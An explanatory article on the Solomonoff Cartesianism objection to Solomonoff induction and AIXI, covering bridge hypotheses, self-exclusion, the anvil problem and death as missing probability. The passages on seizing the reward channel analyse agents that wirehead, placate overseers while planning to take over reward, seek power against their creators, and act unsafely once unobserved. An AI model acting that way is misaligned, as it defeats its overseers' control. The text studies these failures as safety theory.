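# Solomonoff Cartesianism: the objection that ideal induction places the predictor outside the world

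## How Solomonoff induction and AIXI separate the agent from the world

Solomonoff induction, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, is a mathematical ideal of prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. In 2000 Marcus Hutter used it to define an ideal agent, AIXI, which picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Solomonoff Cartesianism is the objection that both ideals place the reasoner outside the world it reasons about, much as René Descartes placed the mind outside matter. Critics usually illustrate this with a robot that runs AIXI and picks up an anvil. They argue that it may well drop the anvil on its own computer to see what happens, because it considers no future in which it has ceased to exist.

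Rob Bensinger put the objection in this form in 2014 in "Solomonoff Cartesianism", an essay written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. Bensinger uses "Cartesianism" to mean reasoning as if one's own computations could not be located in the physical world. The essay is the fourth of five LessWrong posts that Bensinger collected as *Naturalized Induction* (2020). Naturalized induction is the open problem of defining ideal induction for a reasoner that is part of the world. The first three posts concern bridge hypotheses, which link an agent's internal data to particular physical states of the world, and the last, "The Problem with AIXI", discusses attempts to rescue the ideal.

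### Solomonoff induction

The task is to predict a sequence of bits, one at a time. Given the bits so far, the predictor must output the probability that the next bit is 1 and the probability that it is 0. This covers many kinds of prediction, since text, camera images and stock prices can all be written as bits.

Fix a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and call it $U$. A program $p$ is itself a string of bits, and $\ell(p)$ is its length. The method then goes like this:

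1. Give every program the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so that each extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of producing exactly that program by flipping a fair coin for every bit.
2. Run all the programs and strike out those whose output disagrees with the data.
3. Rescale the weights of the survivors so that they add up to 1.
4. Give the next bit the probability that equals the share of weight on survivors that print it.

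The weights of all programs whose output begins with the string $x$ add up to the universal distribution, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes as

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the star stands for any continuation. The probability of a bit $b$ after $x$ is the ratio $\xi(xb)/\xi(x)$, which does the striking out and the rescaling in one go. Some programs stall and never print another bit, so $\xi(x0)+\xi(x1)$ can come out smaller than $\xi(x)$. A probability assignment that leaks in this way is a semimeasure, and one can read the shortfall as the chance that the data stop.

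Suppose, unrealistically, that only three programs exist.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output | Share before any data | Share after the data 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 111111… | 8/11 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 101010… | 2/11 | 2/3 |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 100100… | 1/11 | 1/3 |

The first bit is 1, which all three programs print. The second is 0, which rules out A. B and C keep their weights of 1/32 and 1/64, a ratio of 2 to 1, so the predictor assigns probability 2/3 to the next bit being 1. If the next bit is 0 instead, only C is left and the predictor makes no more mistakes.

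Plenty of methods give simple hypotheses a head start. This one has the standing of an ideal because of a guarantee, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives in a few lines. Score each prediction by its log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that in fact came. Certainty in the right bit costs nothing and a fifty-fifty guess costs 1. The losses over a whole sequence then add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the sequence as a whole. Now, the universal distribution is equivalent to a weighted sum of all the semimeasures that some program can approximate from below, and every computable predictor corresponds to one of them. Call that predictor's own distribution $\mu_i$ and its weight $w_i$. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

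$$\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\mu_i(x) \quad\text{and therefore}\quad L_\xi(x) \le L_i(x) + \log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

where $L$ is the total loss. With weights of $2^{-\ell}$ the extra term is just the length of the predictor's program, give or take a constant that depends on the choice of $U$. A rival whose program takes 1,000 bits can beat Solomonoff induction by about 1,000 bits of loss in total, however long the contest lasts and whatever the data. In the toy case, if the data run 100100…, program C never errs. The mixture loses about 1.9 on the second bit, 1.6 on the third and nothing after that, or 3.5 in all, against a cap of 6.

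The constant cap depends on this way of scoring. For other bounded losses, Hutter proves a bound on the expected excess that includes an extra term. This term grows with the square root of the loss that a predictor using the true distribution would incur. The excess per prediction still shrinks to zero.

No computer can run a method with this guarantee. Sterkenburg traces the proof to Hilary Putnam's 1963 attack on Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. If some computable predictor did match every other up to a constant, one could write a program that runs it at each step and prints whichever bit it gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor would lose at least 1 on every bit. But because a program generates the sequence, another computable predictor gets it exactly right, and the gap between the two grows without limit. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because no program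 can simulate it. Computable approximations converge on its predictions, but no one can tell at any stage how far off they still are.

### AIXI

A Solomonoff predictor only watches. AIXI also acts, and it does so in cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ (a camera image, say) and a number $r_k$, the reward. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. The hypotheses change to match: each is now a program $q$ that takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version of the agent in one line. With $e_i$ as shorthand for the whole percept of cycle $i$, it comes to this:

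$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)=e_1\dots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- $U(q, a_1\dots a_m)$ is what the universal machine prints when it runs environment program $q$ on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The last sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs that answer those actions with exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. This is the universal distribution again, with the actions as a condition. Everything before cycle $k$ has already happened, so programs that got the history wrong contribute nothing.
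- $\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i$ is the total reward from the present cycle to cycle $m$, the last of the agent's life. The designer fixes $m$ in advance and can make it as large as desired, so long as it is finite.
- Each $\sum_{e}$ averages over the percepts that might arrive in a cycle, and each $\max_a$ takes the best action available in a cycle. They alternate because the agent will have seen one percept before it has to choose the next action.
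- $\arg\max_{a_k}$ returns the winning action itself instead of its score.

Suppose one cycle is left and two environment programs remain, with weights 1/32 and 1/64. Under the heavier program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Under the lighter program, the left button gives 0 and the right button gives 3. The left button scores 1/32 and the right button scores 3/64, so AIXI presses the right button, even though the likelier program gives no reward for it. The weights don't need rescaling, since that would not change which score is larger.

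Solomonoff's guarantee for prediction only partly carries over to action. Hutter finds that AIXI's predictions still converge on the true probabilities for the history it experiences, but that no acting agent can have a loss bound like Solomonoff's. A bad prediction adds only a few bits of loss, whereas a bad action can permanently cut off reward. Hutter instead proves a considerably weaker property, Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

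AIXI is also harder to compute. Hutter's 2012 overview describes it as limit-computable, meaning that some program could converge on its choices given unlimited time. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI is not limit-computable in general, but that a version that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward is.

AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI. In each cycle, it runs all agent programs of at most $l$ bits for at most $t$ steps, considers only those it has proved never overestimate their own expected reward, and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. This takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle, and $2^l$ alone is about $10^{301}$ when $l = 1{,}000$.

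### Where the separation sits

AIXI separates the agent from the world in the expression $U(q, a_1\dots a_m)$, where the actions are a free input to the environment program $q$. A program keeps its weight if it prints the right percepts given those actions, whether or not it could also have predicted the actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write this as $\nu(e\,\|\,a)$, with percepts to the left of the double bar and actions to the right. They point out that AIXI's universal mixture is not even a semimeasure over whole histories, because it assigns probabilities only to percepts.

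Hutter originally modeled the agent and the environment as two Turing machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and the work tapes are "mutually inaccessible". So no environment program can alter the agent's memory, slow the agent down, or detect that it is thinking.

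*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a wall between the agent and its environment, with a slit for sensory data, to which Hutter adds a second slit for motor signals. The paper gives a game that this setup fails to capture. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking it requires an enormous calculation. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The payoff therefore depends on how much the agent computes, which neither slit conveys, because an environment program receives only the chosen action.

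The row of maxima also means that when AIXI scores an action in cycle $k$, it assumes it will take the best action by the same rule in cycle $k+1$ and every later cycle up to $m$. Its behaviour adapts to what it sees, but no percept can change its policy, the rule that turns histories into actions. Wyeth and Hutter (AIXI's inventor) therefore call the original AIXI "a Cartesian dualist". They repeat a common comparison with a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and does not suppose that the game is simulating the player. The player can learn the game's rules in any depth, but the player's hands and the brain that does the learning are still outside the game.

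Hutter's 2012 overview calls AIXI "embedded" in an unknown environment, meaning that the agent exchanges signals with it. Critics in the later debate use the word differently, for an agent that is made of parts of its environment and computed by it, and AIXI's equation contains no such agent.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper co-written by Hutter, finds the same "decoupled agency" in the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. The assumption is easiest to see in AIXI because unlimited computing power rules out other explanations for its mistakes.

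### Criticising an ideal that nobody can run

The anvil case matters, even though AIXI cannot be built, because defenders of these constructions offer them as standards. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could be a "gold standard" for induction, and Hutter uses the same phrase for AIXI, which he says practical general-purpose programs should aim for. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), treats Universal AI, the theory around AIXI, as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. If systems get better by coming closer to AIXI, then adding computing power also brings them closer to any flaw in AIXI.

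Sterkenburg doubts that the standard has this much influence. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and some finite limits on running time. Every computable approximation also loses the one property that made the ideal attractive, its success on all computable data. Advice to approximate the ideal then amounts to little more than advice to consider many hypotheses. If that is right, a fault in the ideal need not appear in real systems, and anyone who claims that it does has to show it for the system in question.

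However, Sterkenburg's objection is independent of Bensinger's. Sterkenburg starts from the fact that the method cannot be computed. Bensinger's objection would stand even if a machine could run AIXI exactly, because the actions would still enter $U(q, a_1\dots a_m)$ from outside.

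## Bensinger's argument that the ideal itself is wrong

Each of a Solomonoff inductor's hypotheses is a program, and the program's output is taken to be what the inductor will sense. This is the inductor's only link between hypotheses and experience. Data can change which programs it favours, but not the link. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger calls the link a "bridge axiom" and contrasts it with a bridge hypothesis, a guess about the link that evidence can make more or less probable. An inductor with only the axiom has hypotheses about which program produces its data, but none about which part of the world is its own computation.

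Much of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who made it in a Facebook discussion that Bensinger developed into the essays. *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between "Rob", who presents Yudkowsky's case with Bensinger's additions, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Yudkowsky and Bensinger argue that a Solomonoff inductor treats the world as "a sort of qualia factory", a machine that produces experiences. It looks for the simplest program that could produce its data, but they think it should look for the simplest universe in which something like itself would receive that data.

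### Cai and the missing bridge

Bensinger explains bridge hypotheses with an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees colours in groups of four. So far it has seen cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta, then three more groups, and it has to predict the next. Cai assumes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid. Each tile is white, black or gray and changes by fixed local rules, and the four colours report on the tiles to Cai's south, west, north and east. To predict anything, Cai needs laws for the tiles and also a bridge from shades to colours. Two combinations fit everything it has seen:

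| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, gray looks magenta | The same, except that a gray tile to the north looks cyan |
| Laws | Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white and a gray one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile | Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes |

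B has simpler laws but a more complicated bridge. The two hypotheses predict different colours from here on, so Cai has to weigh the complexity of bridges as well as laws. If Cai didn't penalize complicated bridges at all, it could decide that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some experience. If it penalized them too heavily, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own sensations.

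Bridges can also link an agent's perceptions to its own hardware. Suppose Cai has a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right. Once it links its perceptions to the left side, it can work out that damage there would leave its actions badly matched to its surroundings, so nobody has to program it to fear that injury.

A Cartesian agent lacks this resource because it can't identify itself with any physical process. Bensinger's definition doesn't require the agent to be conscious or immortal, although Descartes did think the mind could exist without the body.

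The opposite mistake, which Bensinger calls naive monism, is to make no distinction between kinds of thing. TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976, produced a tale in which Henry Ant slips into a river and "Gravity drowned." The program represented falling as gravity carrying a character somewhere, as another character might. Gravity had therefore entered the river too, and it drowned because it couldn't swim and had no friend to rescue it. A naive monist might try to calculate the angular momentum of a thought, whereas a Cartesian can't consider that a thought might be a state of some hardware. Bensinger wants an agent that treats data and physical objects as different types but has many possible bridges between them.

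Xia replies that AIXI already has self-models, because an environment program can include a description of AIXI's hardware. If AIXI lacks data about its hardware, engineers can attach a scanner that reports the states of its transistors. This reply has some merit. A program that simulates a whole physical world also needs a routine that picks out one spot in that world, such as a camera, and prints what is there. That routine acts as a bridge, and the universal distribution gives more weight to short routines. AIXI can therefore learn where its camera is, so the claim that it has no flexibility about bridges is too strong.

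Bensinger answers with a narrower claim, that AIXI may predict the scanner's output perfectly and still calculate its future actions as if they will always follow from correct updating on intact memories, because the equation fixes how it will choose. The printing routine links the simulated world to AIXI's percepts, but nothing links that world to AIXI's memory or choices. I think this is the version of the argument that defenders have to answer.

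In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward", partly because designers who draw a permanent line between bridges and physical laws may give one kind the wrong penalty. But without any bridge, Cai would collect colour data that never affected its beliefs. The only alternative Bensinger could name was updateless decision theory, which eliminates beliefs that change as data arrive. A commenter on *Solomonoff Cartesianism* objects that this theory still doesn't specify which universes to consider or how an agent would find its own computation inside one.

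The essay lists three symptoms of Cartesianism in AIXI: immortalism, the failure to consider its own death; preference solipsism, caring only about its own inputs; and non-self-improvement, the failure to see how changes to its hardware could improve its reasoning. Bensinger adds that none of these is necessary or sufficient for Cartesianism. For instance, an agent might seize its reward channel for reasons unrelated to dualism, so each symptom needs its own diagnosis.

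### Outside its own hypothesis class

Every hypothesis AIXI considers is a program, but AIXI is uncomputable, so it is not a program. AIXI thus assigns zero prior probability to any world that contains a machine running AIXI, and Bensinger concludes that no amount of evidence could convince AIXI that AIXI exists. Wyeth and Hutter accept the premise that AIXI is outside its own hypothesis class. They describe AIXI as harder to compute than any environment in the class, so that a process outside the class generates AIXI's history of actions and percepts.

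How much this matters depends on how AIXI's internal workings affect its percepts. AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as input, so a program can predict what a robot arm will do without computing why AIXI moved it. The problem arises when percepts depend on AIXI's internal workings through something other than its actions, as they would with the transistor scanner or a second AIXI in the room. Bensinger argues that two physically identical AIXIs could never fully understand each other, and that neither could draw direct inferences from the other's computations to its own. Xia points out that mathematicians routinely reason about uncomputable things, and that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one. AIXI can likewise have partial models of itself, but not an exact one.

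Soares gives a version of the argument for machines that could exist. Suppose an inductor considers only programs of up to $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. With $l = 20$ and $t = 1{,}000$, it has about a million programs to run, which takes up to about a billion steps per cycle. Any world that contains this inductor must carry out at least those steps, but the inductor considers only worlds that run for at most 1,000 steps per cycle, so it assigns zero probability to its own existence. Raising $t$ doesn't help, because the inductor's own running time rises in proportion.

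An inductor that assigns probability zero to the exact truth can still predict well. For example, a fast program can treat the inductor as a hot box in the corner and get most things right. But an agent smaller than its world always has to use such simplified models, and Solomonoff's method assumes that one of the hypotheses is the real environment. Soares therefore thinks that embedded agents need a theory of logical uncertainty, a way to assign probabilities to the results of calculations they can't carry out. In 2015 Soares saw no satisfactory theory of this kind.

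Bensinger also gives a separate reason why AIXItl can't represent itself, which is that its program is longer than $l$. This is wrong unless $l$ is small. The program has to list every string of up to $l$ bits, run each for $t$ steps and check some proofs, which takes a fixed amount of code plus the numbers $l$ and $t$. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, then with $l$ at a million and $t$ at a trillion, the two numbers add only about 60 bits, and the program is about a hundredth of the permitted length. The running time grows as $t\cdot 2^l$, but the length does not. Bensinger's conclusion still holds, but only because AIXItl is too slow to be among the programs it considers.

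### Seizing the reward channel

Suppose that programmers press a button to reward AIXItl whenever it makes progress on a disease. At first, progress, button presses and a voltage in AIXItl's reward circuit all occur together. Then the button sticks or a wire comes loose, and the reward follows the voltage. Programs that use the voltage now predict reward better than programs that use progress, and the best plan is to control the circuit. Bensinger calls this preference solipsism. It isn't a mistake under AIXItl's decision rule, which counts only reward, but it is a problem for the programmers, and it gets worse as AIXItl learns more about its hardware.

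Extra supervision only delays the problem. Soares imagines an agent that gets reward when smiling faces appear on its video feed. It could put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. Humans could punish such attempts, but the agent would then learn that the humans control the reward, and a capable agent would placate them while it looked for a way to take over the channel permanently. Designers also cannot expect to foresee every shortcut. Soares cites an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002), in which an evolutionary search for an oscillating circuit produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

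Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had modelled the problem in 2011 with a "delusion box", any device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. They compared four agents based on AIXI, which respectively sought reward, a goal, correct predictions and knowledge. The first three would use the box constantly. The knowledge-seeking agent would gain nothing from it, because it can't learn anything new about the world from inputs it writes itself.

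Later work in the AIXI tradition largely accepts this criticism. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) concedes that AIXI can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks because it eventually degenerates into "reward hijacking". In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter write that whatever form of reward its creators chose, AIXI would arguably seek power at their expense.

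But does the fault lie in the induction? Xia says that reward learning and Solomonoff induction are separate issues, and a construction by Alex Mennen bears this out. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing variant of AIXI*, moves the sum of rewards inside the sum over programs and then replaces it with a utility function $u$ that looks at the program itself:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)=e_1\dots e_m} u(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

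The weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ are the same as before, so the induction hasn't changed. The photograph no longer increases the agent's utility, because $u$ counts happy people in the world that $q$ simulates, regardless of what the camera shows. Mennen concludes that there is "no danger of the agent wireheading", that is, of seizing its own reward signal.

Wyeth and Hutter go further and define AIXI for a wide class of utility functions over histories of actions and percepts, and they prove that an optimal policy exists when the function is continuous. Their framework covers Mennen's agent, since averaging $u$ over all the programs that fit a history gives a score for that history. It also covers an agent that counts smiling faces on a screen, which would still use the delusion box. Dropping the reward signal is therefore not enough, because the utility function also has to score the causes of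 the percepts rather than the percepts themselves.

It is hard to give a Solomonoff-style agent preferences about the world rather than about its percepts. Soares asks how one would score an agent by the amount of diamond it makes, with diamond defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The utility function $u$ would have to find carbon atoms inside any program, including programs whose physics has nothing quite like an atom. Soares calls this problem ontology identification. Two programs can also output identical percepts for all possible actions and yet contain different amounts of diamond. No evidence can distinguish them, so if one is 10 bits shorter, it keeps its prior advantage of 1,024 to 1 forever. Bensinger also worries that a dualistic agent with preferences about the world might treat hacking its camera as a way of changing the world.

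Even so, Xia is right on the main point. The seizure of reward is an objection to the goal Hutter gave AIXI, and Mennen's agent shows that one can change the goal and keep Solomonoff induction. Bensinger partly concedes this, since he expects Mennen's approach to make the problem more tractable. The case against Solomonoff induction therefore has to rest on the other two symptoms and on self-exclusion.

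### Is a better predictor already in the mixture?

Xia's best reply uses Solomonoff's own guarantee to argue that "in the limit, AIXI always wins against programs." Any naturalized reasoner that someone could build would be computable, so the mixture already includes it and can do worse than it by at most a fixed number of bits. If naturalized reasoning predicts better, AIXI will come to rely on it.

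Bensinger answers that containing a good reasoner doesn't help an agent unless it can tell when to rely on that reasoner. A machine that ran every program and never updated would also contain a copy of Bensinger, but it would make no use of him. AIXI gives a program more weight only for predicting percepts better than its rivals. Bensinger holds that for every program that models the agent's hardware realistically, some simpler program agrees with it about the past but makes unrealistic predictions about the future.

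Bensinger's rule is too strong in general. A rival program that departs from the laws it has used so far needs extra code to specify when and how. If the laws that explain other machines already imply that a magnet will slow AIXI's right arm, the realistic program is shorter. The rule holds only when the realistic prediction requires something that explaining the past data did not. Changes to AIXI's own reasoning are the hard case, because every environment program leaves the choice of actions to AIXI's equation. The mixture can adopt a naturalized program's forecasts of percepts, but not its forecast that the agent will reason worse after an injury. At most, the mixture can model the injury as a fault in the limbs that carry out AIXI's actions.

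A bound on total loss limits how surprised the predictor will be, but not how much harm a single surprise can do. Suppose that a realistic program R and an unrealistic program M agree on all the data so far, and that M is 30 bits shorter. The odds then favour M by about a billion to one, so AIXI will take an action that R predicts to be harmful unless the harm is about a billion times larger than the gain M predicts. If R is right, AIXI incurs a loss of about 30 bits, which is well within the bound, and M is ruled out. Ruling out M improves later predictions if the action only slowed an arm, but there are no later predictions if it destroyed the machine.

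Xia objects that humans can't foresee the effects of changes to themselves that they have never tried either. Bensinger partly agrees, and gives the example of an unfamiliar hallucinogen. But a person can watch what the drug does to other people, or to mice, and reason that a similar brain will have a similar experience. AIXI can model those brains too, but on Bensinger's account it has no reason to count itself among them. The disagreement is then about how much prior weight an agent should give, before any direct experience, to the idea that it is one physical thing among many.

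### What naturalized induction asks for

Bensinger's naturalized inductor would treat itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it posits. The dialogue only sketches a solution, a prior that favours simple lawful universes joined to experience by simple bridge hypotheses. Xia complains that nobody has shown that this would do any better. Bensinger calls the worry "completely reasonable" but expects that a better method exists, because humans don't drop anvils on their own heads. One parent replied under *The Problem with AIXI* that their children would have made exactly that kind of mistake if nobody had been watching them. Bensinger answered that a naturalized design may be necessary without being sufficient, and that the key question is whether AIXI ever learns to avoid the mistake.

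Soares breaks the problem into three questions, each of which Solomonoff could answer in a line:

- **Which environments?** Solomonoff allowed every Turing machine. Most of those don't contain the agent, so a naturalized version would keep only the ones that do, but nobody has a good definition of what it is for a Turing machine to contain an algorithm. The set also has to include the real world. Current physics looks computable to any finite precision, but physics once looked Newtonian, and an ideal reasoner should be able to cope with another such surprise.
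- **What score?** Solomonoff's predictor watches a fixed stream of bits, so log loss is enough. An embedded agent can build new sensors, or change its surroundings to make them easier to predict, and it isn't obvious whether either should earn it credit. The environment can also alter the agent while the scoring is going on.
- **What prior?** A naturalized prior should favour simplicity, as Solomonoff's does, but program length measures the simplicity of a program, and until the first question has an answer it is unclear what the hypotheses are.

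## Whether AIXI can learn that it can be destroyed or damaged

Yudkowsky calls the case of the robot and the anvil the anvil problem, and Bensinger uses it to illustrate immortalism. The charge of immortalism is that AIXI will never recognise that it is mortal, however much it learns about anvils and computers. This is a stronger claim than that AIXI could die of ignorance, which is true of any learner.

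### Whether an ending costs extra bits

Bensinger argues in three steps:

1. A standard Solomonoff inductor considers only data that go on forever. When AIXI works out what would follow the anvil, it compares different percepts it might receive, and none of its hypotheses is that the percepts stop.
2. A designer could add programs that halt, or a third symbol, next to 0 and 1, that means death and repeats forever. But the extra instruction takes extra bits. For every program that prints the data so far and then halts, a shorter one prints the same data and continues.
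3. Nothing in AIXI's past can make up for those bits, because a working AIXI has never seen its data end. The unending program therefore keeps its lead until the anvil lands.

Xia answers that an endless run of 0s can be a simple guess. After the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, for example, a Solomonoff inductor should give good odds to 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Bensinger grants this but doubts that AIXI's experience before a fatal jump would look so tidy. By then AIXI has a long history in which every run of 0s gave way to a 1 and every punishment stopped. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger compares this to a toaster that keeps burning and cutting its owner in implausible ways one morning. The owner still wouldn't conclude that the universe will end at the next attempt to make toast.

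The first step is wrong as it stands, because the standard hypothesis class already includes programs that stall without a halt instruction. Bensinger mentions these programs in a footnote but doesn't consider them as hypotheses about death.

One of three AIXI specialists who commented anonymously on Bensinger's essays rejects the emphasis on percepts ending, arguing that receiving no more of them is no different from receiving a black image and the same reward forever. AIXI considers every computable pattern of percepts, so it already considers that one. The specialist grants that AIXI might not learn in time that anvils are dangerous, but says the same is true of a person, and that knowing one's own algorithm wouldn't help.

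A test case that comes from neither side shows the limits of both arguments. Suppose AIXI's leading hypothesis is a program that simulates the physics of the room and prints the voltage on the wire from the camera. It has correctly predicted everything AIXI has seen so far, including what anvils do to other machines. When a simulated anvil crushes the camera, the voltage drops to zero, and the program prints blanks from then on. This takes no extra code, whereas predicting that pictures of the lab will continue does. The second and third steps of Bensinger's argument therefore fail in this case. If the reward also arrives by wire and a dead wire counts as 0, AIXI expects zero reward forever after the camera is crushed. If rewards range from 0 to 1, that is the lowest possible reward, so AIXI will leave the anvil alone.

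Now suppose that the anvil would crush only the processor and miss the camera, the arm and the wires. The program feeds AIXI's actions into the simulated room by setting the voltage on the arm's wire to whatever AIXI chooses, regardless of the processor's state. In the simulation, the camera therefore keeps sending pictures and the arm keeps carrying out AIXI's choices, while AIXI's equation goes on picking the best action for every later cycle. AIXI would expect to lose nothing. A more accurate program would let the wire follow AIXI's choices only while the processor works, but this condition would make the program longer, and nothing AIXI has experienced so far requires it. The specialist's reply thus covers the loss of percepts, but Bensinger's argument still holds for the loss of the ability to choose.

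### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death within AIXI's own mathematics. They read the shortfall in its semimeasure as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die:

$$L_\nu(h a) = 1 - \sum_{e}\nu(e \mid h a)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action just taken, and $\nu$ is an environment. If the agent receives no percept after acting, it can never act again, because its policy is defined only for histories that end in a percept.

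They then prove that no policy's value changes if one replaces the missing percept with a "death-state", in which a special percept with a reward of 0 repeats forever. This nearly proves the specialist's claim that death is no different from a fixed percept with a fixed reward, but the result holds only if that reward is zero.

Because death counts as zero reward, whether an agent that already knows its true environment avoids death depends on the sign of its rewards. If rewards are never negative and some available action has an expected value above zero, the agent will not take an action that is certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever it can, because zero is the highest value available. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but here it can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one.

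In a small environment from Wyeth and Hutter's work on utility functions, subtracting a constant from every reward changes whether the agent avoids death. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes these values to −2 and −1/3. The agent now chooses action 2 because dying soon stops the losses.

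Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They concede that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death. In a computable world that carries no such risk, the estimate tends to zero. Martin and colleagues prove that it also tends to zero in a risky world, along the history the agent experiences. For every computable risky environment, AIXI's mixture contains a safe twin that gives the percepts the same relative probabilities but has no chance of death. Each step the agent survives despite some risk is evidence for the safe twin, and the agent can't learn from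 the only event that would favour the risky environment, its own death.

Suppose that AIXI gives even odds to a safe world and to one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step, and that the two agree about everything else. After $n$ survived steps, its belief in the deadly world is

$$\frac{0.9^n}{1+0.9^n}$$

which is 26% after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. Its estimate of the risk in the next step falls from 5% at the start to 2.6% and then to 0.05%. Any Bayesian would reason this way, and in the deadly world only about one agent in 194 would survive long enough to become so confident. With a constant risk like this one, no agent survives forever, so a theorem about the limit has little bearing on it. The theorem matters more where danger is rare or fades with time, because an agent can then survive for long enough to become overconfident.

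The theorem also covers only the actions that the agent takes. In an example from the same paper, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An agent that never jumps sees nothing that distinguishes a world where jumping is risky from an otherwise identical one where it is safe, so it still believes that a jump might kill it. It becomes sure that it will live forever only because it never jumps.

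Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the shortfall has much to do with death, and say they know of no strong arguments that the shortfall and death tend to coincide. The shortfall exists because no algorithm can pick out all the programs that will stall, so the mixture has to include them. They suggest that the shortfall can equally be read as total ignorance about what comes next, where the missing probability could be divided among the possible continuations in any way. They prove that the Choquet integral, a standard way of calculating expected values under such ignorance, gives the same result as the usual formula for discounted rewards. AIXI's mathematics therefore allows for death, but AIXI wouldn't necessarily expect to die when the anvil lands.

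### Teaching AIXI by small penalties

Perhaps AIXI's programmers could train it to act as if it were mortal, even if it doesn't believe it is. Xia suggests lowering the reward slightly whenever AIXI starts to lift the anvil, and rewarding it for moving away from a volcano. Bensinger replies that some dangers come without warning. Programmers can punish a robot for going near a cliff if its job is to cure cancer, but not if its job is to rescue mountain climbers, because it has to work at the edge.

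Bensinger also has three objections to the penalties themselves:

- AIXI would learn what its programmers consider deadly. If it expected them to overlook some exotic threat, it would expect no penalty and ignore the danger.
- Small, brief penalties don't teach AIXI to fear an endless run of zeros. If it suspects that a heap of reward lies at the bottom of the cliff, it may jump to find out. To prevent this, the expected penalty might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could hope for, and fear of it could then dominate everything AIXI does.
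- AIXI would notice that a hand moves towards a button before each penalty. It would have good reason to try the edge when nobody is watching, and it would find that the penalties had stopped.

Xia replies to the first objection that Solomonoff inductors generalise extremely well. If AIXI has been penalised for approaching eight deadly things, it should recognise the ninth. The anonymous specialist adds that designers can begin as parents do, with very bad rewards and some deception, and that AIXI explores no more than is strictly rational, but still expects this kind of control to be very hard to maintain over long periods. Better generalisation also strengthens the third objection, because the accurate lesson for AIXI to learn is that penalties come from people, not from cliffs.

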